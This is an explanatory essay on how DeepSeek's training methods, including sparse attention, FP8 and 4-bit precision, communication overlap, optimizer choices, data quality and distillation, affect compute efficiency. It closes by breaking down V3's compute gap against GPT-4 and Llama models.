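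DeepSeek estimates that with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per generated token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs, although V4-Pro has more active parameters. The cache is about 2% of what a common grouped-query design would need. The FLOP figure converts operations at other precisions into FP8 equivalents, so part of the saving may come from lower precision rather than fewer operations. The savings are also smaller for shorter texts. DeepSeek started V4's pre-training with ordinary dense attention on passages of 4,000 tokens, and introduced sparse attention only when the passages reached 64,000 tokens.

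### Eight-bit numbers

FP8 training saves machine time by using numbers with fewer bits. A chip stores a fractional number much as scientific notation does, with a sign, an exponent that sets the rough size and a mantissa that holds the digits. BF16, the usual format for training large models, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. E4M3, the FP8 format that DeepSeek used, has 1 sign bit, 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Three mantissa bits allow only eight steps between one power of two and the next, so from 1 to 2 the format can represent only multiples of 0.125. Its largest number is 448, and its smallest positive number is about 0.002.

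To fit numbers into this narrow range, the software multiplies a group of them by a factor that makes the largest 448, rounds the results, and divides by the same factor afterwards. The standard practice was to use one factor for a whole matrix, so a single outlier could cause small values to round to zero. For example, if the largest number is 1,000, the factor is 0.448, and a value of 0.002 becomes 0.0009, which rounds to zero.

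DeepSeek used much smaller groups. Activations, the intermediate results inside the network, get one factor for every 128 numbers from the same token, so a vector of 7,168 numbers has 56 factors. Weights get one for each 128-by-128 block. An outlier can then harm only the numbers in its own group. For the backward pass, earlier systems switched to a format with a wider range but less precision, but the small groups let DeepSeek keep the more precise format throughout.

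When DeepSeek grouped the activation gradients into 128-by-128 blocks, training failed for a 16-billion-parameter model in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects this happened because some tokens have far larger gradients than others, so very different numbers in a block spanning 128 tokens had to share a scaling factor.

Adding up the products causes a second problem. Multiplying two large matrices means adding thousands of small products, and each addition to a large running total can lose the last digits of the number being added. DeepSeek found that the fast multiplication units on its H800 chips kept only about 14 bits in the running total, and in a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. After every 128 products, DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial sum to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, where it applies the scaling factors and continues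 the addition in 32 bits.

DeepSeek also left the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits: the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back, the router that selects experts, the normalization steps, and attention. The optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to register in an 8-bit number.

### What FP8 costs in quality

DeepSeek tested the method by training two models in both FP8 and BF16, one with about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with about 230 billion on 0.9 trillion. In both cases, the FP8 model's loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 model's. DeepSeek considers this difference well within the random variation between training runs.

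Even a 0.25% difference in loss can represent a fair amount of compute. At a loss of 2.0, it is a difference of 0.005. By the Chinchilla equation, which has a floor of 1.69, a developer at that loss would need about 11% more compute to improve by 0.005. So the tests don't rule out that FP8 wastes up to about a tenth of the compute, though it may well waste none.

The tests also stopped at about a tenth of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3, so they couldn't have caught errors that build up late in training. Zhao and colleagues say that full-scale ablations would have been too expensive, so DeepSeek tested each technique on smaller models before a single full run. V3's strong results are somewhat reassuring, but nobody has a BF16 version to compare it with.

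### Why the FLOP count stays the same

Multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as one FLOP, just like multiplying two 16-bit numbers. The formula 6 × active parameters × tokens doesn't depend on precision, so V3 would have needed the same 3.3e24 FLOP in BF16. FP8 lets a chip perform those operations faster, and on the H800 it doubles the peak rate. Circuits for multiplying shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and each number needs half as much memory traffic.

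FP8's compute-equivalent gain is therefore, by definition, 1x at best, and slightly less if it harms the model. It can't help close a compute gap measured in FLOP.

FP8 reduces GPU-hours, but by less than half, because it speeds up only some of the work. Suppose a training step spends 60% of its time on multiplications that FP8 makes twice as fast. The step then takes 40% + 30% = 70% of its original time, a speedup of about 1.4x. FP8 also reduces the memory that activations take up and halves the bytes needed to send tokens between GPUs.

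Other labs can copy most of this. DeepSeek has released its FP8 multiplication software, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have built-in support for scaling factors on small groups.

### Four-bit weights

DeepSeek reduced some of V4's numbers to 4 bits. The format it uses for the experts' weights can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, and each group of 32 weights shares a scaling factor. Rounding a finished model this coarsely could damage it, so DeepSeek trains the model to tolerate the rounding.

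*DeepSeek-V4* describes a process in which the software rounds the 32-bit master weights to 4 bits at each step, then converts them to FP8, which loses nothing further because FP8 can represent the rounded values exactly. Training then runs as before, and the software applies the corrections to the master copy. When the model generates answers for reinforcement learning, it uses the 4-bit weights directly, which saves memory and ensures that it learns from the same behaviour users will see.

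DeepSeek introduced the 4-bit weights only in post-training, so they didn't reduce the cost of V4's pre-training. They do make the model cheaper to run and to improve by reinforcement learning. On existing chips, multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, but DeepSeek says future hardware could do it a third more efficiently.

### Hiding communication behind computation

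Because V3's experts sat on different GPUs, nearly every token had to travel in each of the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers. Epoch AI estimated how long this would take if DeepSeek did nothing about it. Each token sends a vector of 7,168 numbers, at two bytes each, to 8 experts:

2 × 8 × 7,168 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 1e20 bytes

The links between servers carry about 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU, so 2,048 GPUs take 11 days and 7 hours to send 1e20 bytes. That covers only the outward transfer in the forward pass. The results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass repeats both transfers. Epoch AI concluded that communication alone could easily have taken longer than the 55 days of the whole run.

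DeepSeek's limit of 4 servers per token halved the number of slow transfers in the worst case, and sending activations in FP8 halved the bytes on the outward trip. Together, these changes cut the 11 days to less than 3. The savings were smaller on the return trip because DeepSeek kept the results in BF16 to protect accuracy.

Communication still took about as long as computation, so chips that alternated between the two would have spent half their time waiting. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, does both at once. It splits the work on each small portion of a batch into computing attention, sending tokens to experts, running the experts and collecting their results. It then pairs the forward pass of one portion with the backward pass of another, so that the network carries data for one while the chips compute for the other. If the overlap were perfect, this would roughly halve the time.

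DualPipe also shortens another kind of waiting. DeepSeek divided V3's layers among 16 groups of GPUs, which pass each portion of a batch along like an assembly line, so groups near the end are idle until the first portion reaches them. DualPipe feeds portions in from both ends. By DeepSeek's formulas, an ordinary schedule with 16 groups has 15 idle slots, compared with 7 for DualPipe, although the slots differ in length. But DualPipe requires each GPU to hold two copies of its parameters. Wang and Kantarcioglu note that later work found a simpler version that doesn't need the two-way feeding.

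For this overlap, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processors on each chip for communication, which left about 15% fewer for the model. Zhao and colleagues reported that a training step took 19.9 seconds, and that the chips were still idle for about 2 of those seconds while the pipeline filled and emptied.

For V4, DeepSeek combined communication and computation in a single program that handles the experts in waves, so the chips can start on one wave while the next is still arriving. DeepSeek reports that this made generation 1.5 to 1.7 times faster than good software that keeps the two separate, and nearly 2 times faster in cases such as reinforcement learning, where a few long answers often delay the rest.

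### How well DeepSeek used its chips

Epoch AI put V3's utilization at 23%. Training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3e24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, or 9.6e9 GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged 3.4e14 FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, a plug-in card with an FP8 peak of 1.5e15 FLOP per second, so the chips ran at about 23% of their peak.

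Zhao and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek used the faster SXM version. They give a utilization of 39%, or 44% by another way of counting, measured against the BF16 peak. Their numbers imply that this peak is about 0.99e15 FLOP per second, half the FP8 peak. They also counted the arithmetic for attention, which the simple formula leaves out.

All of these percentages describe the same speed. Zhao and colleagues measured 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, which would get through 14.8 trillion tokens in 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. The differences come entirely from what one counts and which peak one divides by:

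| Computation counted | Peak rate | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | FP8, PCIe version | 23% |
| Parameters only | FP8, SXM version | 17% |
| Parameters and attention | FP8, SXM version | 20% |
| Parameters and attention | BF16, SXM version | 39% |
| The same, including attention to later tokens, which the model ignores | BF16, SXM version | 44% |

V3 did most of its multiplications in FP8 but computed attention at higher precision, so neither peak is quite right for it. Measured against the FP8 peak, DeepSeek's chip utilization was lower than Epoch AI thought. V3 trained as fast as a 16-bit run would at 39% of the BF16 peak. FP8 doubled the peak rate, but the communication, idle time and extra scaling work of a sparse model offset much of that gain.

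The choice of peak matters when a lab doesn't publish its token count and outsiders have to estimate the training compute from its chips. Someone who knew only that V3's pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours, and assumed 40% of the FP8 peak, would estimate 7.6e24 FLOP. That is more than twice the 3.3e24 FLOP calculated from the model's size and training text, so they would calculate a compute gap less than half as large.

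## Optimizers, training objectives and data

Latent attention and FP8 training leave the number of operations in a training run almost unchanged. A developer can get more capability from each operation by changing the optimizer, the training objective or the training text. Better text may have saved more compute since 2019 than all the changes to published model designs.

### How Muon adjusts a weight matrix

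After each batch of text, the training software calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, updates each parameter separately and divides the size of each change by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Muon, which was developed in the nanoGPT speedrun, updates each weight matrix as a whole.

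A matrix acts more strongly in some directions than in others, and its singular values measure these strengths. Gradients tend to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, so a step that simply follows the gradient changes the model in only a few ways. Muon makes the singular values of the step nearly equal, which mathematicians call orthogonalizing the matrix. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, it does the following:

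1. It adds G to a running total of past gradients: M = 0.95 · M_old + G.
2. It divides M by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and calls the result X.
3. Five times in a row, it replaces X with 3.4445·X − 4.7750·(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X.
4. It multiplies X by the learning rate and subtracts the result from W.

The third step changes each singular value x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ and keeps the directions the same. After five rounds, singular values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.68, 0.71 and 0.70. The weakest direction then has about as much influence as the strongest, although it started with a ninetieth of the strength.

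Muon's extra arithmetic adds little to training time, since an optimizer usually takes only 1 to 3% as long as the forward and backward passes. Muon also stores one running total per parameter, while AdamW stores two. Developers still use AdamW for the parameters that Muon doesn't suit, such as those that convert tokens to vectors.

### Moonshot's twofold claim

The best-known claim for Muon comes from Moonshot. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that the original version lost its advantage in larger models and longer runs, where some parameters grew too large. They fixed this by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step, as AdamW does, and by scaling each step to the shape of its matrix. They then trained dense models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted a curve for each optimizer:

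Muon: L = 2.506 · C^(−0.052)

AdamW: L = 2.608 · C^(−0.054)

Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss. That is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9x, which Moonshot rounds to 2x.

AdamW's curve is slightly steeper, so Moonshot's equations imply that the gain shrinks by 8 or 9% with every tenfold increase in compute. The largest run used to fit those equations took about 3.5e20 FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's 3.3e24 FLOP, a gain of 1.9x would fall to about 1.35x. The published exponents are rounded, so the gain at that scale could be anywhere from 1.1x to 1.6x.

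Moonshot also trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice, once with Muon and once with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored higher on the programming test HumanEval (37.2 to 29.3) and on competition mathematics (19.8 to 16.1). The two were level on MMLU, and the AdamW version scored higher on BBH (45.3 to 43.2).

### The retests

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many claims of new optimizers beating AdamW came from weak baselines. A new optimizer looks better than it is if researchers tune it carefully but copy AdamW's settings from an old paper. The Stanford group found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model twice as fast.

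The group then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, adjusting one setting at a time until no change improved the loss. No optimizer beat AdamW by more than about 1.4x. Muon's gain was around 1.3x for small models and 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters, where its average benchmark score was slightly lower than AdamW's. Curves fitted to these runs predict that AdamW would be slightly better than Muon at 7 billion parameters, though the group trained no models that large.

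Moonshot searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon, which should have favoured AdamW. But its AdamW learning rate for a model with 545 million parameters was 0.0009, while Wen and colleagues settled on 0.004 to 0.008 at about that size. This suggests that Moonshot's AdamW baseline trained more slowly than it could have, but doesn't prove it, because the setups differ in other ways. Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross late in training, as the learning rate falls. Moonshot compared its two 16-billion-parameter models partway through a planned run of 5.7 trillion tokens, before such a crossing could have happened.

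The retest may itself have been unfair to Muon. The best settings change with model size, and a full search on large models takes too much compute, so researchers extrapolate from small ones. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, derived rules for how each optimizer's learning rate should change with the model's dimensions. Muon kept a gain of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with these rules, but the gain soon vanished with the wrong scaling. The researchers also show that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss changes the compute estimate by 40%, which makes such comparisons easy to get wrong.

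Other groups' results vary widely. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which tested models of up to 720 million parameters, found that two refinements of AdamW did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mostly to small batches. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, and that this advantage holds or grows with larger batches. *Muon* (2025), which studies the optimizer with latent attention and mixture-of-experts, found that Muon used 48 to 52% of AdamW's FLOP, which supports Moonshot's result.

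The most recent figure for Muon's gain over AdamW is 1.55x, from *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), where the two optimizers' curves had nearly the same slope. The paper promotes a variant of Muon, for which it claims 2.01x, so the researchers had little reason to exaggerate the gain from Muon itself, although a weak AdamW baseline would inflate both figures.

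| Comparison with AdamW | Model parameters | Muon's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4B to 1.5B | 1.9x |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1B to 1.2B | 1.3x, falling to 1.1x |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.2B to 1.4B | 1.4x |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | up to 4B | 1.1x to 1.2x |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* | up to 6.7B, 0.8B active | 1.55x |

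For a large, well-tuned run, a speedup of 1.1x to 1.5x seems a fair guess. Muon is not the only optimizer with a larger claimed speedup. Wen and colleagues list ten new optimizers, eight with a claimed speedup of 2x and one with 3x. Anyone who takes developers' figures at face value will therefore overestimate how much of a compute gap a lab can close.

DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, so Muon can't explain that model's efficiency. The company adopted Muon for its next generation of models, and in *DeepSeek-V4* it credits the optimizer with faster convergence and more stable training.

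### Multi-token prediction and residual connections

In ordinary pre-training, the model learns to predict only the next token. Multi-token prediction trains it to predict later tokens as well. At each position, DeepSeek-V3's main network produces a vector and uses it to predict the next token. A small extra module, with one Transformer layer, combines that vector with the true next token and predicts the one after it. Training adds the module's error, at a reduced weight, to the usual loss. This encourages the main network to produce vectors that contain information about later tokens.

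DeepSeek's technical report on V3 compares models trained with and without the module. DeepSeek removed the module before testing, so both versions were the same size. In models with about 16 billion parameters, the extra objective raised the MMLU score from 50.0 to 53.3 and the HumanEval score from 20.7 to 26.8. In models with about 229 billion, HumanEval rose from 44.5 to 53.7, but MMLU fell from 67.5 to 66.6. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the larger gain amounts to 15 more correct programs.

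Multi-token prediction hardly changed how well the models predicted ordinary text at either size. Its compute-equivalent gain, measured by loss, is therefore about 1x, and the extra layer adds a few percent to training compute. The clearest benefit comes after training, when the module can predict a token ahead and speed up generation. DeepSeek kept the method unchanged for V4.

V4 also changes the residual connections, which carry information from one layer to the next. Normally each layer adds its output to a single vector that passes through the network. An earlier design, hyper-connections, uses several parallel vectors and learns how to mix them. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, because the mixing repeats at every layer. If it enlarged the vectors by 10% each time, they would grow about 300-fold over 60 layers. DeepSeek's version allows only mixing matrices with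 no negative numbers, in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Each new vector is then a weighted average of the old ones, so the mixing can't amplify them. In the paper that introduced the method, Xie and colleagues report that it lowered the loss of a 27-billion-parameter model by 0.021 and increased training time by 6.7%. At a loss of about 2 and a scaling exponent of 0.05, achieving the same reduction by scaling alone would take roughly 20% more training compute.

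### Better training text

The formula 6 × active parameters × tokens gives the same training compute for a token of spam as for a token from a physics textbook. A developer who replaces spam with textbook text can get a better model from the same number of FLOP.

The simplest way to improve training data is to filter it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. More recently, developers have started from a scrape of the whole web and trained a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. They also adjust the shares of code, mathematics and ordinary prose, and the order in which these are used in training. Moonshot saved its best text, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and reasoning, for the last 500 billion tokens of its 5.7-trillion-token run.

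Other methods create new text. An existing model can write explanations, exercises and worked solutions, which researchers call synthetic data. Companies also pay doctors, programmers and scientists to write problems in the areas where they want the model to improve. For reinforcement learning, companies build copies of websites and computer systems where the model can practise.

Moonshot's experiment with two optimizers also allows an incidental comparison of training text. Its AdamW model has almost the same design as a small model that DeepSeek trained with AdamW on slightly more tokens. Moonshot's model scored 60.2 on MMLU, and DeepSeek's scored 53.3. On MBPP, a programming test, the scores were 49.2 and 36.8. Switching Moonshot's model from AdamW to Muon added only 0.2 points on MMLU and 3.7 on MBPP. Training settings may explain part of the gap between the two companies' models, but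 the difference in training text is the most likely cause.

### What the data is worth in compute

The most direct test is *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. The essay compares seven public model recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb. It reports results for small models trained on all 49 combinations, some of them at several sizes to draw scaling curves.

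Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different texts, so the study used scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. For each newer model recipe or dataset, it found the smallest training run that matched the 2019 baseline's score. At a budget of 1e19 FLOP, six years of improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x for data and 3.7x for model recipes.

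Multiplied together, the data and model gains would come to 44x. But changing data and model together gave a measured gain of 1.57x a year, which compounds to only about 15x over six years. The authors describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Additive effects on scores don't guarantee that the compute savings multiply, however, so the 44x is best treated as an upper bound.

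It is unclear whether better data would contribute the most at frontier scale. The essay itself suggests that filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste. A large model can tolerate more mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it. Much of the work on model design also went into keeping very large runs stable, which brings no benefit in a run of 1e19 FLOP.

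The ranking of datasets also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, which includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did much worse on these English multiple-choice questions than models trained on OpenWebText. A programming test would probably have given a different ranking. The experiment also left out synthetic text and paid expert data, so it may miss some of the most valuable recent improvements.

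Gundlach gives data a smaller role. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, with a model trained on fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text. OpenAI probably used about 100 billion for the original, which suggests a 3x to 4x reduction. For the smallest GPT-2, the reduction was closer to 10x. However, OpenAI had probably trained on a small dataset about ten times over, and a model learns less from repeated text. Gundlach guesses that quality alone, with the size of the dataset held fixed, gave a 2x to 4x gain. He attributes the rest to using enough text and using it properly.

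*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8 to the 600-fold fall in cost from GPT-2 to nanochat, Karpathy's cheap replacement for it. The guess is within the range of the other estimates, but it comes from a rough division of the total, not a measurement.

Even the highest of these figures, 12x over six years, is only about 1.5x a year. A follower one year behind its reference model could expect a gain of about that size from better public text. To gain more from data, it would need its own filtering methods, its own experts or text written by other models.

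### Does data explain most measured progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the progress credited to algorithms. He points out that forecasters credit algorithms with whatever progress compute can't explain, which hides the contribution of data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he considers practically identical to Meta's Llama 2 in design and training setup, yet far more capable. He attributes the difference almost entirely to data, especially synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what the benchmarks test. He also mentions that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI labs as far as he could tell.

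Millidge acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 example supports him less clearly than he suggests. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. For models of equal size, that is 18 times as much compute, which is a separate factor from data quality. He proposed the better test of using an old and a new training recipe on both old and new data. The experiment on Patel's site did almost exactly that, and its results support him, at least for small models and easy questions.

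Epoch AI largely agrees, and considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the argument. But it isn't convinced that their effects are large enough to explain the measured efficiency gains. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic text still find very fast gains, such as the 6x a year estimated by Ho, Denain and colleagues.

This is better evidence against synthetic text as the main cause than against data in general. Leaving out those models doesn't remove the benefits of filtering and a better data mixture, which produced the whole 12x in the controlled experiment. Some undisclosed synthetic text probably also remains in the samples. In Epoch AI's own earlier work, most of the measured progress came from using data more efficiently, which gives Millidge some support. But small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse that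 result, and Epoch AI calls it weak evidence.

Better algorithms and better data both lower the compute a lab needs, so either can support the innocent explanation. But data is harder for outsiders to check. DeepSeek's released weights show how many experts V3 has, while the training text remains private.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation inflates apparent efficiency because the teacher's compute isn't counted. Suppose a lab uses 1e25 FLOP to train a teacher and 1e24 to train a student that performs equally well. The student appears ten times as efficient, although training both took 1.1e25 FLOP. Distillation also can't easily produce a model better than its best teacher, so Epoch AI warns against treating the compute saved as extra effective compute at the frontier. A lab can distill another company's model without stealing weights or methods by collecting its answers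 through ordinary access, though the provider's terms may not allow this. A lab can also use its own models as teachers. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

### Gains from post-training

Post-training can improve a model's scores a great deal for relatively little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, without reasoning training, a developer would have needed roughly ten times as much training compute to match early reasoning models on benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems). An older, rougher estimate put the efficiency gain from most single post-training techniques between 5x and 30x. Anthropic has given a figure of 3x a year for post-training as a whole, but without explaining how it arrived at it.

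The 10x gain is specific to tasks that benefit from long reasoning, and it would probably be much smaller on a test of factual recall. Part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use, because a reasoning model writes far more text before it answers. The training can take little compute, as it did for R1.

Reasoning training can badly distort a compute gap. Suppose observers compare a follower's reasoning model with an older model that answers immediately, and find that the follower used a tenth of the expected compute. Reasoning training alone could explain that, even if the follower's pre-training was no better than anyone else's.

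Comparing base models, which haven't yet had post-training, avoids most of this problem. Neither model has had reasoning training, both answer at similar length, and the formula 6 × active parameters × tokens covers nearly all the compute that went into them. The comparison is still imperfect because many developers now put worked solutions and model-written text into the last part of pre-training, which can give a base model some of the skills that post-training used to provide.

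## Whether the gains account for DeepSeek's results

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the innocent explanation. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, a month before R1, which added reasoning training. The company disclosed far more about how it trained V3 than American companies usually do. The case is old now, but it started the argument about strong models trained on little compute.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3

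DeepSeek says it trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3e24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800-hours in total, with 2.664 million for pre-training and the rest for preparing the model for longer texts and for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total would cost $5.576 million.

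This sum leaves out earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek pointed out. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, it probably covers only a small part of what V3 cost to develop. The omission matters much less for measuring a compute gap than for estimating what it takes to build a company like DeepSeek, because the figures for other developers' models leave out their research too.

Outsiders can check the size of the model, because anyone can download V3's weights and count them. Epoch AI did a quick version of this from the model's configuration file. V3 has 58 layers with 256 routed experts each, and every expert consists of 3 matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers:

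58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 653 billion

The experts account for nearly all of the 671 billion parameters DeepSeek claims. Each token passes through only 9 experts per layer, including the shared one. Counting 9 experts per layer instead of 256 gives about 23 billion active parameters. Attention and the remaining layers add 14 billion, for a total of about 37 billion.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can check how many tokens V3 was trained on. Amodei makes this point in a footnote to his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, although he otherwise takes the $6 million figure at face value. If DeepSeek had really trained V3 on 30 trillion tokens, the training would have taken 6.7e24 FLOP, and any compute gap calculated from the reported figure would be twice its true size.

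There are some reasons to believe the reported number. Epoch AI considers 14.8 trillion tokens in line with other models of this scale. The published figures are also consistent with each other. DeepSeek reports 3.7 days of training per trillion tokens on 2,048 chips, which comes to 55 days for the whole run, at a speed those chips can easily reach. But all the figures come from DeepSeek, and a company that invented one of them could have adjusted the others to match.

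Estimates made from the chips alone were less accurate. A commenter replying in the LessWrong thread *artemium's Shortform* assumed 40% utilization, which gives about 5.6e24 FLOP, 1.7 times the figure from the model's size and the amount of training text.

### Three reference models

The size of V3's compute gap depends heavily on which older model is used for comparison. The last column of this table shows how fast efficiency would have had to improve for V3 just to match each one.

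| Reference model | Released | Training compute | Compute gap | Time before V3 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2e25 FLOP | 6x | 21 months | 2.8x |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 6.3e24 FLOP | 1.9x | 8 months | 2.6x |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 FLOP | 11.5x | 5 months | over 300x |

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so the figure used here is an outside estimate. An error of a factor of 2 wouldn't change the conclusion. The rate would be 1.9x a year if GPT-4 took 1e25 FLOP and 4.2x if it took 4e25. Most estimates of the yearly trend are at least 3x, so ordinary progress could have closed this gap.

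But V3 did better than GPT-4, so the efficiency gain must be larger than the compute gap. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3* gives the model a score of 132 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out 14 months after GPT-4 and improved on it, scores 128, so V3 is at least 4 points ahead of GPT-4. If gaining those 4 points takes about 3 times as much compute, as Meta's models roughly suggest, the required rate rises from 2.8x to about 5x a year. That is above the best-known estimate from 2024 but below Epoch AI's best guess of 10x.

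GPT-4 was also hard to match. Epoch AI notes that it led the index for about a year after its release, longer than any model since.

How much V3's particular methods explain depends on GPT-4's design, which OpenAI has also kept private. If GPT-4 was a dense model, V3's mixture-of-experts design could account for the whole factor of 6. Unconfirmed reports, however, describe GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model too, with fairly few, large experts. In that case, V3's finer and sparser experts might have halved the compute, and 21 months of progress in public training data might have halved it again. Together, these gains would come to 4x at most, leaving a factor of 1.5 or more to be explained by better tuning and whatever DeepSeek had learned about preparing text.

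Llama 3 70B took only about twice as much compute as V3, but efficiency gains have to explain more than that difference, because V3 is also a much better model. Meta's model from April 2024, presumably the 70B version, scores 121 on the index, 11 points below V3. According to Epoch AI, the best score among models without reasoning training has risen by about 6 points a year. At that rate, V3's lead equals nearly two years of frontier progress, though it came out only eight months later.

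Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage to algorithmic progress, since Llama 3 70B lacks many of V3's design innovations, and suspects that DeepSeek also had better data. The first explanation is surely right, but calling it progress over time is a little misleading because many of the innovations were already public when Llama 3 came out. For example, DeepSeek had described its fine-grained experts in January 2024.

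### Why Llama 3.1-405B makes V3 look so cheap

Many observers in December 2024 were thinking of Llama 3.1-405B when they said how much compute a model like V3 should need. Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy as saying that this level of capability is "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs". Karpathy's example was Llama 3.1-405B, which used 30.8 million GPU-hours, while V3 appeared to be stronger and used 2.8 million.

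No estimate of the yearly trend explains a factor of 11.5 in five months. At 3x a year, efficiency improves 1.6x in five months, and at 10x a year it improves 2.6x. That leaves a factor of 4 to 7, which must come from a difference between the two labs.

That difference had already appeared with DeepSeek's previous model, V2, released in May 2024, less than three weeks after Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI estimates V2's training compute at 1.02e24 FLOP, based on 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion tokens. That is about a sixth of the compute used for Llama 3 70B, yet both models score 121 on the index. On the hardest questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, V2 scored 42% and Llama 3 scored 41%. V2's index score is based on only a few benchmarks, so the match may be less exact. But three weeks of progress can't explain a sixfold difference in compute. If DeepSeek's figures are true,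 it was already about six times as efficient as Meta when it was still little known outside China.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose a standard dense Transformer over a mixture-of-experts model to make training more stable. The design hardly differs from Llama 2's, and Meta credits the improvement mainly to better data and more compute. The dense design was a reasonable choice for a company with up to 16,384 H100 chips available for a single run, because a failed run would have cost Meta far more than the extra compute did.

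Meta made no obvious mistake within that design, and Llama 3.1-405B was well proportioned for a dense model. Meta trained small models with compute budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP to find the best split between parameters and text, then extrapolated to the full budget. The extrapolation gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta built. But Llama 3.1-405B is an inefficient reference for V3 because it is dense, a design Meta chose out of caution, so its training compute overstates what that capability requires.

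### Splitting the gap

The gap between V3 and Llama 3.1-405B is easy to break into parts. The GPU-hours for Meta's models come from Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1-405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute | 3.3e24 FLOP | 3.8e25 FLOP | 11.5 |
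| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.18e18 | 1.23e18 | 1.04 |

Almost all the difference in compute comes from the first row. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, but V3 uses fewer parameters for each token.

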